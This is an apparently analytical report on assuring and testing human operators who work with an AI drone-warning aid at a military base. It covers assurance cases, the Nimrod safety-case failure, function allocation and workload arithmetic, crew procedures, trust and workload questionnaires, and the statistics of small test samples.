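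The section on assurance cases in the department's guidebook contains little about people beyond one optimistic line, which claims that such cases ensure effective testing of the interactions between operators and autonomous systems. An assurance case can show that nobody has tested an interaction, but someone still has to fund and run the test. The department concedes elsewhere in the guidebook that its models and measures of human-machine teams are neither comprehensive nor mature.

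The September guidebook also excludes decision aids that do not physically act, such as the warning aid. The guidebook's advice on defeaters would still suit the aid well, because most of the doubts concern how two people will respond to a flag. The aid's programme manager would have to use that advice with the list of human subjects from the February guidebook, add procedures, and fit the result into the phases that Kapusta and colleagues describe.

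This also has to happen while the design can still change. If crews work badly with the aid, they may be right to distrust it, and a clearer display or a different split of tasks will help more than teaching them to trust it. Once the army has bought the hardware, it may be able to change only the training course.

### The danger of seeking confirmation

The developer often writes the assurance case because it usually knows the system best and has most of the evidence. But it also wants the customer to accept the system. The main objection to assurance cases is that such an author will look for evidence that the claim is true, and may produce paperwork that persuades everyone without finding the system's faults.

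In a well-documented British example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, soon after it had refuelled in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence's project team, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the *Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that competent work on the safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

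Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for more than thirty years, and had treated the safety case as a way to document that belief. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make the extent of this clear to its customer. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases across the ministry because they were long and obscurely worded, were routinely written by contractors, and lacked input from the people who operated the equipment.

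The Nimrod's fault was in its fuel and hot-air systems and had nothing to do with AI or training, but the warning aid's case could fail in the same way. A developer whose aid had served another army for several years might assume that the human side was sound and collect documents to show it. Leaving out the operators would matter even more than it did for the Nimrod, because most of the claims in the example are about how crews behave at the end of a long night, which operators know.

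Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice and accept evidence that it is, while people who set out to show that it is unsafe look for different evidence and read the same evidence differently. She thought that safety engineers should spend their effort trying to show that a system is unsafe. She also complained that supporters of safety cases had produced little evidence that the method makes systems safer.

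The frozen-screen trial illustrates her first point. An engineer who hoped that crews would pass might freeze the screen early in a shift, when a dozen objects were moving across it and the sudden stillness was obvious, while one who hoped to catch them out would wait until four in the morning, when the sky was almost empty and a still picture looked normal. Both trials would be honest, and both engineers could truthfully report that they froze the screen without warning. If eleven of twelve crews passed the first trial and five of twelve passed the second, an assurance case with only the first result would be true but badly misleading.

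The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found that developers of AI systems often do not follow best practice in human-systems integration and seldom analyse the context in which people will use a system. If the developer of the warning aid had skipped that work, whoever wrote its assurance case would have to build the human part afterwards from whatever documents existed. Haddon-Cave found a similar problem in British safety cases for older equipment, whose writers had searched archives for old design papers when they should have looked at the aircraft.

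### How well the replies work

Supporters of assurance cases can answer that a good case includes the search for faults. The Department of Defense's instructions on defeaters require the author to write down why each claim may be false, which is close to what Leveson wanted. In the example, "the screen froze only when the sky was busy" would be a defeater, and the night trial could remove it.

Listing defeaters helps only if the list includes ones that are hard to answer. An author who wants approval can choose easy ones, and the department's wording allows the author to answer a defeater with a counterargument where a skeptical reader would want a trial. A developer might write, for example, that operators are professionals and will notice a frozen screen at any hour. People other than the author should therefore supply some of the defeaters, preferably before the trial results come in.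 Instructors know which parts of a course soldiers forget, and crews who have stood night watches with older equipment know which steps people skip. Unresolved defeaters should also stay visible in the version that goes to the decision authority.

Independent review is another answer. Kapusta and colleagues separate review from acceptance, but they ask the developer to set the protocols and criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence, and they do not require any reviewer to be independent. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but this did not help because the adviser did not read the reports. A reviewer of the warning aid's case would need time, the raw recordings of the trials, someone who understands how crews work, and the authority to refuse. It would be sensible to ask the reviewer to write the strongest argument that the claim is false, so that approval required more than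 a signature.

The best answer is evidence that the developer did not produce. Independent operational testers choose their own conditions and use ordinary crews, so their results can contradict the developer's case, which the developer's own documents rarely do. For example, they might freeze the screen at four in the morning because the base would be on watch at that hour. Leveson's objection also applies less to such a test, because the testers have no contract that depends on the result.

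Operational testing comes late and cannot replace the argument. The Department of Defense warns that tests of AI-enabled systems cover too few situations for their results to be sufficient on their own. An operational test of the warning aid might include a handful of crews, one site and a few types of drone. The assurance case therefore needs to include an explanation of why the result should hold for other crews at other bases, so that a reviewer can challenge it.

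The replies therefore meet the objection for only some of the six claims. Claims about the frozen screen, the timing of the steps and the results of the course are specific enough for an outsider to test, and a developer who exaggerated them would risk being publicly contradicted. The claim about limits is much harder to check because nobody has a full list of the aid's weaknesses, so the independent testers may miss the same drones that the developer missed. The upkeep claim concerns software that does not yet exist when the army approves the aid, so independent testers can examine only the plan for later tests before fielding. For these two claims, the army would rely mainly on the honesty of whoever maintains the case and on reports from its own crews.

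Haddon-Cave proposed that the ministry keep the method but make the documents shorter, write them in-house and in plain language, and rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would start from the danger. These changes address the writers' attitude and the paperwork, but they do not provide the evidence Leveson demanded that the method works. Kapusta and colleagues report no results from any programme that has used their process, so they offer no evidence that crews with an assured system make fewer mistakes than crews without one.

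## Design analysis: who does which task, and by what procedure

Engineers can produce the first evidence about the warning aid's crew before anyone builds the aid. They list the tasks, decide who does each one, add up the time the work takes and draft the steps. The results can rule out a design, because training can't make the steps work if they take longer than a drone takes to reach the base.

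An early start matters particularly for training. In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, a review of research on dividing work between people and machines, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) warn that programmes that find a bad division late may try to make up for it with procedures and training.

In its human engineering standard, *MIL-STD-46855A*, the Department of Defense (2011) asks for these analyses as early as possible, but contractors do not always have a reason to do them. Ratanaphruks (2026) argues in *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* that Pentagon contracts often omit human factors requirements, and that bidders competing on price then give the work low priority.

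### Dividing the work

A function allocation starts from the mission, here to warn the base in time, and lists everything that must be done to accomplish it. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, first asks whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, someone has to divide the work between people and machines. For the warning aid, both answers are no, because nothing requires the army to remove the crew and the software alone would raise about ten false alarms a night.

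For each task, the engineers then record authority (who carries out the task during operations), responsibility (who must answer for the outcome, to the army or in law) and ability (the information, skill and time the task demands). A first draft for the aid might look like this.

| Task | Who does it | Who answers for it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the whole radar picture | Operator, or crew chief during a camera check | Crew chief | A display that includes unflagged objects, and practice in searching by eye |
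| Sort objects and flag suspected hostile aircraft | The aid | Not settled | Training recordings that resemble the local sky |
| Check a flag against the camera | Operator | Operator | A camera that works at night, and 30 seconds |
| Decide whether to sound the alarm | Crew chief | Crew chief | The operator's finding, and permission to act at once |
| Notice that the aid has stopped | Operator | Crew chief | A sign that the picture is live |
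| Brief the next crew | Outgoing operator | Outgoing crew chief | A record of the night's flags and faults |

*The generative paradox* (2026), a paper on AI and human capability, notes that a person who detects an error may not have permission to override the system, and that formal authority does not make anyone competent. A crew chief who must telephone headquarters before sounding the alarm lacks permission. One who may sound it at will but has never seen a drone on the camera has the authority but not the competence.

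The paper also proposes judging an allocation by the skills people gain or keep under it. The army could keep operators able to search unaided by reserving half an hour of each shift, away from the live screen, for practice on recorded flights.

The oldest guide to filling in the second column is the Fitts list of 1951, which compares what machines do better, such as repetitive routine tasks, with what people do better, such as improvising. But the list covers only one task at a time. Feigh and Pritchett also require that each person be able to do all their assigned tasks together, including the talking and waiting that teamwork creates. In the draft, the crew chief therefore takes over the search during a camera check.

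### Leftover tasks and unplanned monitoring

Designers who start from the software often allocate tasks differently. They automate whatever the technology allows and leave the rest to the crew, a method researchers call leftover allocation. Each remaining task may be easy, but together they can add up to a badly designed job. The operator might have to look for missed drones, notice when the computer freezes, restart it, answer the radio and type the log, all of which draw on different information and interrupt one another.

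Many of the tasks left to people are monitoring tasks that nobody planned. The software handles ordinary conditions, so a person has to watch for the others. But experiments in the 1990s found that people are poor at monitoring automation. The psychologist Paul Fitts suggested that machines should monitor people instead. The aid's designers could follow his advice in a small way by adding a separate device that sounds a tone when the picture stops updating, so the operator wouldn't have to notice that it had frozen.

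*Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's report to NASA on research at Georgia Tech, gives a measure of how scattered the work is. The analyst describes the team's work as a hierarchy of functions and counts those that belong entirely to one party. In a model of an airliner's descent, 14 of 21 functions belonged entirely to one party when the flight deck was highly automated, and 16 of 21 when it was mostly manual. Because the count depends on how the analyst draws the hierarchy, it can help compare two designs for the warning aid but would make a poor pass mark.

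The table above gives each task a fixed owner. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of the field, warns that traditional allocation methods struggle with highly autonomous systems and that rigid roles can make a team less flexible. But people find their work harder to predict when the division of tasks keeps changing. In the draft, the search passes to the crew chief at every flag, so both people can learn to expect it. If software moved the search back and forth based on an estimate of the operator's workload, they would have to keep checking who was responsible for it.

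### Who answers for a missed drone

In the second row of the table, the aid decides what to flag, but software cannot be held accountable for a missed drone, so the army may well blame the crew chief. Researchers call this position a double bind because the chief must either keep checking the software's decisions, which takes time, or trust them without good grounds.

Johnson's team simulated the descent under four divisions of work and counted the functions that the automation controlled but the pilot was still responsible for. The count rose from zero in the mostly manual version to three in the most automated one. Each of these functions created extra monitoring, such as confirming that the aircraft was heading for the right waypoint. The simulated pilot dropped these checks when hurried or when the workload reached its limit, which is when the pilot had the least time to catch an error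 in any other way.

The pilot in this simulation was a computer model, and the modellers specified which checks it would make when hurried. The simulation therefore illustrates the danger but does not measure how often real pilots would skip a check. The count of zero mismatches is also debatable, because it depends on the assumption that certified automation can bear responsibility for heading, airspeed and vertical speed. If only people can be responsible, every version has three more mismatches.

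The army could close the gap by giving the crew chief more control, such as a setting that makes the aid flag more objects when an attack seems likely. It could also limit the chief's responsibility to keeping up the search and acting on flags in time, and hold the official who accepted a 5 per cent miss rate responsible for the misses that rate implies. If the army doesn't settle who is responsible, operators may blame themselves. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which people working with AI blamed themselves disproportionately for failures but shared the credit for successes.

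### Handovers

Tasks are most likely to be missed when they are transferred, so the allocation should state what triggers each transfer. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (2026) gives examples from automated logistics. Authority moves from the system with the overall picture to a local one when, for instance, that picture is older than a set limit or differs too much from the sensor readings. If neither system has a reliable picture, the equipment stops and waits for clearance.

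The warning aid could use the same kind of trigger. When the picture is more than five seconds old, the operator would switch to the plain radar display and search by eye. The logistics default would not suit the base, because a drone will keep coming while the crew waits for clearance. If the radar fails as well, the crew needs another way to keep some watch, such as sweeping the camera across the most likely approach and asking a neighbouring post to report what it sees.

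A change of shift is also a handover. In an experiment with several simultaneous tasks, *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) found that reports combining the outgoing worker's account with the system's records had a higher estimated usefulness than reports from either source alone. The workers' accounts also included strategy and warnings that the records lacked. Nobody had yet tested the reports on people taking over the work, so the benefit to an incoming crew is still a guess. The same division of labour still makes sense for the aid. Software can list the night's flags and freezes, and the outgoing operator can add warnings, such as that gulls rise from the marsh at dawn.

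### The time budget

At the quiet base of the earlier examples, the operator would spend six minutes a night on about 12 flags, at 30 seconds each. If the army used the aid beside the rubbish tip, a thousand gulls would each cross the radar's field a little under twice an hour, making 1,800 crossings an hour in total. The aid would flag 5 per cent of them, or 90 an hour.

The operator's load is the number of alerts in an hour multiplied by the seconds each one takes, divided by 3,600. Ninety alerts at 30 seconds each take 2,700 seconds, a load of 75 per cent. If the gulls make 3,000 crossings on a busy morning, the resulting 150 alerts take 4,500 seconds, a load of 125 per cent. The operator can check only 120 alerts in an hour, so 30 are left at the end and a new alert must wait 15 minutes.

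*MIL-STD-46855A* requires this comparison of the time tasks take with the time available, and a check on which tasks overlap, for both individuals and the team. The standard's clauses on workload set no percentage at which a person counts as overloaded, so the army has to choose a limit and justify it. At a load of 75 per cent, the operator needs the remaining quarter of an hour for the radar search and the log. If telling the crew chief about each alert takes another five seconds, the load rises to 87.5 per cent.

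The table shows what three changes would do to the original figures.

| Arrangement | Load at 90 alerts an hour | Load at 150 alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, 30 seconds per alert | 75% | 125% |
| Redesign: the camera turns to each flag automatically, and a check takes 20 seconds | 50% | 83% |
| Second operator: they split the alerts, but coordination adds 5 seconds to each | 44% each | 73% each |
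| Changed procedure: three alerts in five get a 10-second check, the rest 30 seconds | 45% | 75% |

The second operator has to be a third crew member, because if the crew chief took half of the alerts, nobody would be free to search the rest of the sky. The changed procedure is cheapest, but it relies on a rule for choosing which alerts get only ten seconds. If the rule were "slow objects", an enemy could exploit it by flying slowly. The redesign avoids both problems if someone does the calculation before the contractor settles the design of the camera mount.

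These figures are all averages, so they don't show the effect of alerts arriving in bursts. If 90 alerts arrived evenly, one every 40 seconds, the operator would finish each check ten seconds before the next alert. Alerts that arrive at random bunch together, and a standard queueing formula puts the average wait before a check at 45 seconds. The crew's usual 40 seconds brings the total to 85, so the alarm for a drone 80 seconds away would on average come five seconds too late, although the operator's load is only 75 per cent. With the faster camera, the average wait falls to ten seconds and the alarm comes after an average of 40 seconds.

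Gulls trigger alerts in clusters because a flock takes off together. If six alerts appear at once and the drone is third in the queue, the operator finishes checking it after 90 seconds. A rule to check the nearest fast-moving object first could let the operator give the warning in time without changing the hourly workload.

Feigh and Pritchett observe that constant overload is easy to see and usually corrected quickly, while short peaks are harder to predict. They compare the problem with a fire station, which needs enough staff for a fire even though the staff spend much of their time waiting. A crew with six minutes of flags a night will also have many long quiet stretches, which carry their own risk of boredom and lost attention.

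Simulation can compare different ways of dividing work between people and AI. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, modelled a vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the road ahead. The AI judged the footage quickly, but its accuracy varied greatly with terrain; the human was slower but more consistent. In some versions a person had to approve the AI's judgement, and in others the AI could override the person or hand over the hard cases. Changing only this arrangement significantly changed the results. Enlarging the map alone also changed how some arrangements performed relative to the others.

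An army should therefore be wary of assuming that a division of work that suits the quiet base will also suit the one beside the tip. However, the simulated people followed simple rules. In one version, the level of confidence the person required fell a little after each correct AI decision and rose by 20 per cent after the vehicle hit a mine. Real operators may lose trust faster or never regain it, which could change how the arrangements rank.

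### Writing and walking through the procedure

The allocation supplies most of the procedure. Each task becomes a step, and each handover becomes something that one person says and the other confirms. For a single flag, the first draft might read:

1. The operator calls out the flag and its direction.
2. The crew chief answers "my search" and takes over the radar picture.
3. The operator points the camera and reports "hostile", "harmless" or "unsure".
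4. If the report is "hostile", or "unsure" with the object inside one kilometre, the crew chief telephones the people who control the base's weapons.
5. The crew chief sounds the alarm.
6. The operator says "my search" and takes the radar picture back.

For critical tasks, *MIL-STD-46855A* lists many things to examine, including the information a person needs, the information they have, the time available, the feedback after an action and the chance to recover from a mistake. In step 4, for example, the crew chief needs the object's distance. If the display hides the distance whenever the operator zooms in, the step will fail however well the crew performs.

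The engineers then walk through the draft with experienced operators in front of a mock-up, which can be as simple as printed screens on a table. One engineer reads out events while the operators point to what they would look at and say what they would do. A former crew chief might explain that chiefs wear a headset and would not hear step 1. The engineers record each place where someone hesitates, lacks information or assumes the other person has the task.

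Engineers can run a cruder check on a computer. Johnson's simplest simulated operator never forgets, delays or tires, so it can show whether a procedure would succeed if people followed it perfectly. If it fails even then, the engineers must change the procedure or the design; otherwise, the procedure is worth testing with people.

The walk-through should include failures, because the standard requires analysis of degraded as well as normal operation. If the telephone line is dead and the chief spends 20 seconds redialling at step 4, the alarm sounds after 60 seconds instead of 40, which halves the time people have to reach shelter. Swapping steps 4 and 5 removes the delay without any drawback.

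A late handover is harder to fix. If the crew chief is on the radio when a flag appears, the operator turns to the camera and nobody searches the sky. The procedure could require the operator to wait for the words "my search", but then a slow answer would delay the check. As a compromise, the operator could wait three seconds, then start the check and call again. The engineers should also freeze the mock-up partway through a camera check, when the operator is looking away from the radar picture. They might then decide to add a running clock to the display and have the chief read it aloud when taking over the search.

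Each fix adds a step, and long procedures cause problems of their own. Feigh and Pritchett found that people work around automation or stop using it when the design dictates too much of what they do. The crew chief should therefore be free to skip the camera check when a drone is clearly heading for the fuel store.

### Tired and overconfident crews

A programme's function allocation can show that the tasks fit into the time available only by assuming how fast people work, so its assurance case should state the 30 seconds per alert as an assumption. Feigh and Pritchett caution that many problems with an allocation show up only in detailed simulation or real operations.

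The assumed speed probably came from rested people at a mock-up. If a tired operator takes 40 seconds per check at four in the morning, 90 alerts fill the entire hour. The engineers can calculate the effect of a slower check, but not how much slower a tired person will be or whether that person will skip it. A walk-through cannot answer these questions either. It also cannot show whether operators would notice a frozen screen, because the people discussing it around a table already know it has frozen.

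Overconfidence can even make workload figures look better. An operator who assumes that every alert beside the tip is a gull may dismiss each one after a five-second glance. Ninety alerts then take up 12.5 per cent of the hour, and the operator might report a comfortable shift on a workload questionnaire. On this calculation the crew has more spare time than any other in the table, but it is also the most likely to dismiss a real drone.

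## Measuring operators: skill tests, questionnaires and recorded behaviour

Training quality is how well a course has prepared operators to use the system in actual operations. To measure it, testers have to watch that operator sort flags whose correct answers the testers already know, because anyone who read only the operator's questionnaire would think the course had worked.

A good score after the course does not prove that the course produced it. Soldiers who had spent years on air defence radars might pass with little instruction, while recruits who later took the same course might fail. To check, testers can also test the soldiers before the course, or test similar soldiers who have not taken it. The official who approves fielding mainly needs the final score, because the safety of the base depends on it. The army also needs to know how much the course improved scores before it sends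 other units on it.

### Four kinds of test

A knowledge test checks whether operators know the procedures in the manual, such as what to do when the clock on the display stops. It is cheap to run, and someone who does not know the steps is unlikely to carry them out. But a good score may be a poor predictor of later performance. In the 1995 study *Measuring knowledge organization as a method for assessing learning during training*, programming students judged how closely pairs of concepts from their course were related, and researchers scored the answers by their similarity to an expert's. The scores rose significantly after the course but did not predict results in a take-home exam 12 weeks later. A programming exam is very different from a night watch, but the finding is a reason not to substitute a written test for a practical one.

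In an applied-skill test, operators do the job on the real equipment or a simulator. For the warning aid, testers might play the crew 120 flags from recordings it has not seen. Twenty of the flags would be hostile, about the same share as the aid produces. At 30 seconds a check, the test takes an hour and covers as many flags as the quiet base gets in ten nights. It would show whether the crew can tell a drone from a gull, but not whether the crew stays alert through a night with only a dozen flags. Testers therefore also need to run some full-length shifts, with a drone arriving near the end.

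Testers can also check whether operators know the aid's limits by showing them objects and asking whether the aid will flag each one. An ordinary mix of objects makes this test too easy. The aid judges 95 per cent of objects correctly, so an operator who believes it never makes a mistake would also predict its response correctly 95 per cent of the time. About half of the test objects should therefore be ones that the aid got wrong in earlier trials. Even then, a perfect score shows only that an operator can predict mistakes that somebody has already found.

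Asking operators whether they feel ready is the cheapest way to assess them but gives the weakest evidence of skill. The US Navy gives students a six-item questionnaire at the end of a course, according to CRESST, an educational research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. Students rate how far they agree with statements about, for example, whether the training met their needs and whether the classroom and the order of the lessons helped them. An instructor could learn from the answers that a mock-up was useless, but they would not show whether the students would notice a frozen screen.

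Confidence can still be worth measuring. *Self- and Team-Efficacy in Military Trainees* (2023) evaluated two questionnaires about trainees' confidence in themselves and their teams, because many earlier studies had used questions that weren't designed for the military. During the skill test for the warning aid, testers could ask operators how sure they are of each answer. An operator who is 90 per cent sure about each of 50 flags should get about 45 right. If the operator gets only 30 right, the course has left them overconfident.

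### Questionnaires about training and trust

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, has produced two short questionnaires that testers can give to operators. One of them, the Operational Assessment of Training Scale (OATS), covers the training the operators received. Lillard, Vickers and colleagues designed it with the Army's test organisation and, in *Measuring Training Efficacy* (2022), checked which answers tended to rise and fall together. The answers formed two groups, or factors, one for the relevance of the training and one for its efficacy. A six-item version, with three questions on each factor, also fitted the data well.

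The abstract doesn't give the number of respondents. In any case, a good fit shows only that the questions consistently measure two things, not that operators who rate a course highly perform better. If crews gave the warning aid's course a low relevance score, testers might follow up and discover that the course used daytime recordings even though the crews mostly work at night. A high score would be less informative, because operators can't mark a course down for leaving out a weakness they don't know about.

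The Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, has nine items. In four, operators rate whether they understand what the system should do, its capabilities and limits, and how it carries out tasks. In the other five, they rate its performance, including whether it is consistent, helps them and rarely surprises them. Wojton, Porter and colleagues tested the scale in 2020 on two independent samples, one military-affiliated and one civilian. In both, the answers formed two factors, understanding and performance, and the scores predicted people's scores on related measures.

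That study left open whether the scores predict what people do. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) analysed data from 294 participants recruited online. They had to sort live cartridges from empty casings, by hand or with an automated aid called Helper. Helper was right 90 per cent of the time for half of the participants and 60 per cent for the rest. Some participants read an explanation of how Helper worked, while others read a text of similar length that did not explain it. Everyone completed TOAST three times.

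In the first round, participants chose whether to use Helper for each object. Trust scores fell among those with the 60 per cent version and did not change significantly among those with the better version, so the questionnaire scores did reflect the aid's poor performance. In the second round, participants had to commit to four objects at a time, and trust fell for both versions. The penalty for an error ranged from 1 to 100 points, so the researchers could measure how much each person's reliance on Helper changed with the stakes. The final TOAST scores had almost no correlation with that measure (−0.03).

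The study had 294 participants, enough to detect even a fairly weak relationship. But they were playing for a bonus of at most a dollar, and the researchers suspected that the random order of the penalties had made the result less clear. Another 120 people quit early, and 63 per cent of them came from the groups that read the explanation, so those who stayed may have been unusual.

A study of military pilots had a similar result with a different trust questionnaire. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 active-duty aviators completed four sessions of a simulated flying task with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Their stated trust did not predict how much they used the automation, but they followed its prompts more often when their workload was higher. Seventeen people are too few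 to rule out a moderate link between trust and use, but a programme that wants to use trust scores as evidence of behaviour would have to show that the link exists.

*Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (2024) found that researchers had given little thought to how well trust measures work in operational environments. Mezzacappa and colleagues (2025) have since measured trust in autonomous weapon systems at six events where soldiers with relevant training used them in realistic settings. But even in the field, an operator can sincerely agree with TOAST's statement about understanding the system's limitations and be wrong. The warning aid's testers should compare that answer with the operator's result on the prediction test, because operators who are sure they know the aid's limits but fail to predict its mistakes are more dangerous than those who admit they do not know.

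### Workload, usability and awareness

The NASA Task Load Index asks people to rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Higher numbers mean more load, so poor performance gets a high number. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* based the index on ratings of ten workload factors in 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. In the full version, people also compare the six aspects in pairs and choose the one that added more to their workload, which gives each aspect a weight from 0 to 5.

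The weights can change the result considerably. Suppose an operator gives the following ratings, with weights in parentheses: mental demand 80 (5), time pressure 85 (4), effort 70 (3), frustration 55 (1), performance 30 (2) and physical demand 10 (0). The plain average is 55, but the weighted score is 71. Like *MIL-STD-46855A*, the index sets no limit for overload, and test planners who choose one must say whether it applies to the weighted or unweighted score.

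The System Usability Scale has ten statements about how easy a system is to use, and converts the answers to a score from 0 to 100. The score is not a percentage, and neutral answers throughout give a score of 50. Researchers have validated the scale well, but *Development and Validation of the NASA Modified System Usability Scale (NMSUS)* reports that astronauts in spacecraft tests questioned whether its statements suited what they were doing. Soldiers might object too, since one statement is about wanting to use the system frequently, and the warning aid's crew has no choice about using it.

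If testers rewrite such a statement, the old validation may no longer apply. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of a widely used trust questionnaire, warns that researchers can easily invalidate a scale by altering its parts. An army that changed the wording for its crews would have to test the new version, as NASA did.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In a simulator, testers can measure it by stopping the exercise without warning, blanking the screens and questioning the operator. They might ask the warning aid's operator how many objects were within two kilometres, which one was behaving least like a bird, and where it would be in 20 seconds.

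*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that operational testers have no single standard measure and must weigh the drawbacks of each option. Testers cannot pause a real drone flight to ask questions. They can ask over the radio while the crew keeps working, but this adds a task and may direct the crew's attention to the object it had overlooked. They can also ask operators to rate their own awareness afterwards, but people cannot report what they never noticed. For this crew, a screen that pauses for questions also looks much like a frozen one, so testers should not use pauses with crews who have yet to take the frozen-screen trial.

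### Several records of the same event

Testers can check whether operators who trust an aid also hurry their checks if they collect survey answers and recorded behaviour from the same crews on the same shift. Suppose instead that they find in March that a third of camera checks were too short, and a survey of other crews in June finds high trust in the aid. They cannot tell from these results whether the trusting operators were the ones who hurried.

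The equipment can log each flag, where the camera pointed and for how long, while a recorder captures what the crew says. After the shift, the operators fill in the questionnaires before anyone tells them how they did, because a crew that has just learned it missed a drone may rate everything differently. An interviewer then replays particular moments and asks the operators what they were thinking. If the log shows a four-second check of a hostile drone, the operator may explain that they took it for a gull, had a radio call waiting or could not get the camera to focus. Of these problems, only mistaking the drone for a gull is clearly one for the flag-sorting course to address.

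*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* shows how recorded behaviour can change the interpretation of low trust ratings. Brewer and colleagues studied a platoon from Fort Carson, Colorado, whose soldiers trained in simulation and then on the actual vehicles before a series of gunnery exercises. The soldiers reported low to moderate trust. Even after substantial training, they did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology. The researchers suggested that the soldiers were reacting to equipment that was new to them and still early in development. The trust ratings alone might have led someone to order more training. Gunnery totals ranged from 299 to 685 points over seven engagements, and recordings of crew talk showed that the better crews spoke more formally and used more words about seeing and hearing.

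Questions tied to the event are also easier to interpret. Lee (2025) reported this in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, based on a pilot study that asked about a particular machine and task, although some participants seemed to have copied and pasted their answers. Testers could ask operators whether they would have sounded the alarm based only on the warning aid's flag at 3.10, when the camera had fogged over, instead of asking whether they trust the aid.

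### What small samples can support

If 18 of 20 crews pass the skill test, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true pass rate runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. As in the frozen-screen trial, this result supports a claim that at least two in three crews would pass, but not that at least nine in ten would. If a course prepared only three crews in four well enough to pass, 18 or more of 20 crews would still pass in about one test in 11.

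Each crew's result is also uncertain. If the pass mark is 19 of the 20 hostile flags, a crew that recognises 95 per cent of such flags in the long run will fail about a quarter of the time, and a crew that recognises only 85 per cent will pass about 18 per cent of the time. Longer tests reduce both errors, so testers have to balance the number of crews against the time they spend on each.

Measuring rare mistakes takes far more trials. Suppose testers stage 30 visits by friendly helicopters, each with a different crew, and no crew reports one as hostile. If the true rate of this unsafe response were 9.5 per cent, the chance of 30 clean trials would be 0.905 to the power of 30, or about 5 per cent. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is therefore about 9.5 per cent. At a base that friendly helicopters visit twice a week, a rate that high would mean about ten wrong reports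 a year. Testers would need 299 clean trials to lower the bound to 1 per cent.

Thirty trials provide less evidence if they come from only a few crews. If five crews take six trials each, and each crew tends to repeat its own habits, the results are closer to five independent observations than to 30. In the extreme case, where each crew behaves the same way in all six of its trials, the upper bound rises to 45 per cent.

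Few armies will stage 299 helicopter visits before they field a warning aid. They can make a weaker claim, or limit the harm from a mistake, for example by requiring the gunners to check with air traffic control before they fire. They can also keep counting after fielding, since that base would get about a hundred real visits a year. The claim in the assurance case should state the task, the rate and the confidence, because "the crews are trained" is too vague.

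### Which crews take the test

All these calculations assume that the tested crews resemble those who will use the aid. Suppose half of the army's crews are experienced and pass 95 per cent of the time, while the rest are new and pass 75 per cent of the time. The pass rate across the army is then 85 per cent. If commanders send only experienced crews, 19 of 20 will typically pass, and testing another hundred such crews will make the estimate more precise but leave it about ten percentage points too high.

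Commanders may skew the results without meaning to, by sending their best crews because the test matters or by keeping their weakest at home because those crews still need practice. Drawing crews by lot reduces this bias, but testers should also record each crew's experience, the date of its course and the reason for any withdrawal. If five of 25 chosen crews withdraw and 18 of the other 20 pass, the pass rate is 90 per cent among the crews tested but could be as low as 72 per cent for all 25.

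A random sample can still miss an important group. The night shift might consist mostly of new soldiers, or reservists might staff the bases in winter. Testers can sample each group separately, and should then report each group's results separately, because a good average could hide a base where most crews fail.

### Fading skills and software updates

Scores taken while the aid is running may hide a decline in operators' ability to search without it, because the aid itself can raise the scores. In the study by Ranes and colleagues, pilots who used the automation for an extra tenth of the time scored about one point higher. Testers who time a crew's search with the aid off also need that crew's score from the end of the course. Without it, they cannot tell whether the crew has lost the skill or, having learned with the aid, never had it.

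An update can make a training course out of date in a day. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, says that the operational test agency tests upgrades that materially change a fielded system's performance. Some updates could go untested under this rule and still cause trouble for a crew. In the marsh example, suppose the system produces ten false flags a night both before and after an update, but the number over the marsh rises from one to six. The average score would not change, but an operator who still believed every marsh flag would raise six false alarms a night, when the army allows one.

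The army could catch this by giving crews who know the old version the prediction test on the new one. If they pass, a short notice about the changes may be enough. If they fail, they need a refresher before the army installs the update. New recruits cannot stand in for them, because recruits have no old habits to unlearn.

Experience alone will correct some habits. Participants in Porter and Fealing's experiment, who saw whether each decision was right, settled into a steady pattern of reliance after about 15 trials on average, although 12 per cent never did. At 12 flags a night, the warning aid's crew might adapt to false flags within two nights, because the camera soon shows them that the object is a bird. They have less chance to learn from misses. With two hostile drones a night and a 5 per cent miss rate, the aid misses one about every ten nights, and the crew may never hear of it if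 the drone turns back. A refresher should therefore concentrate on misses.

Little direct evidence supports any particular interval between refreshers. The 12-week result for programming students concerned how well a test predicted an exam, not how fast skills fade, and the experiments on trust were too short to show fading. The army would have to measure how fast crews' skills fade, for example by testing separate groups of crews one, three and six months after the course. Testing the same crews each time would give them practice and make the skill seem to last longer.

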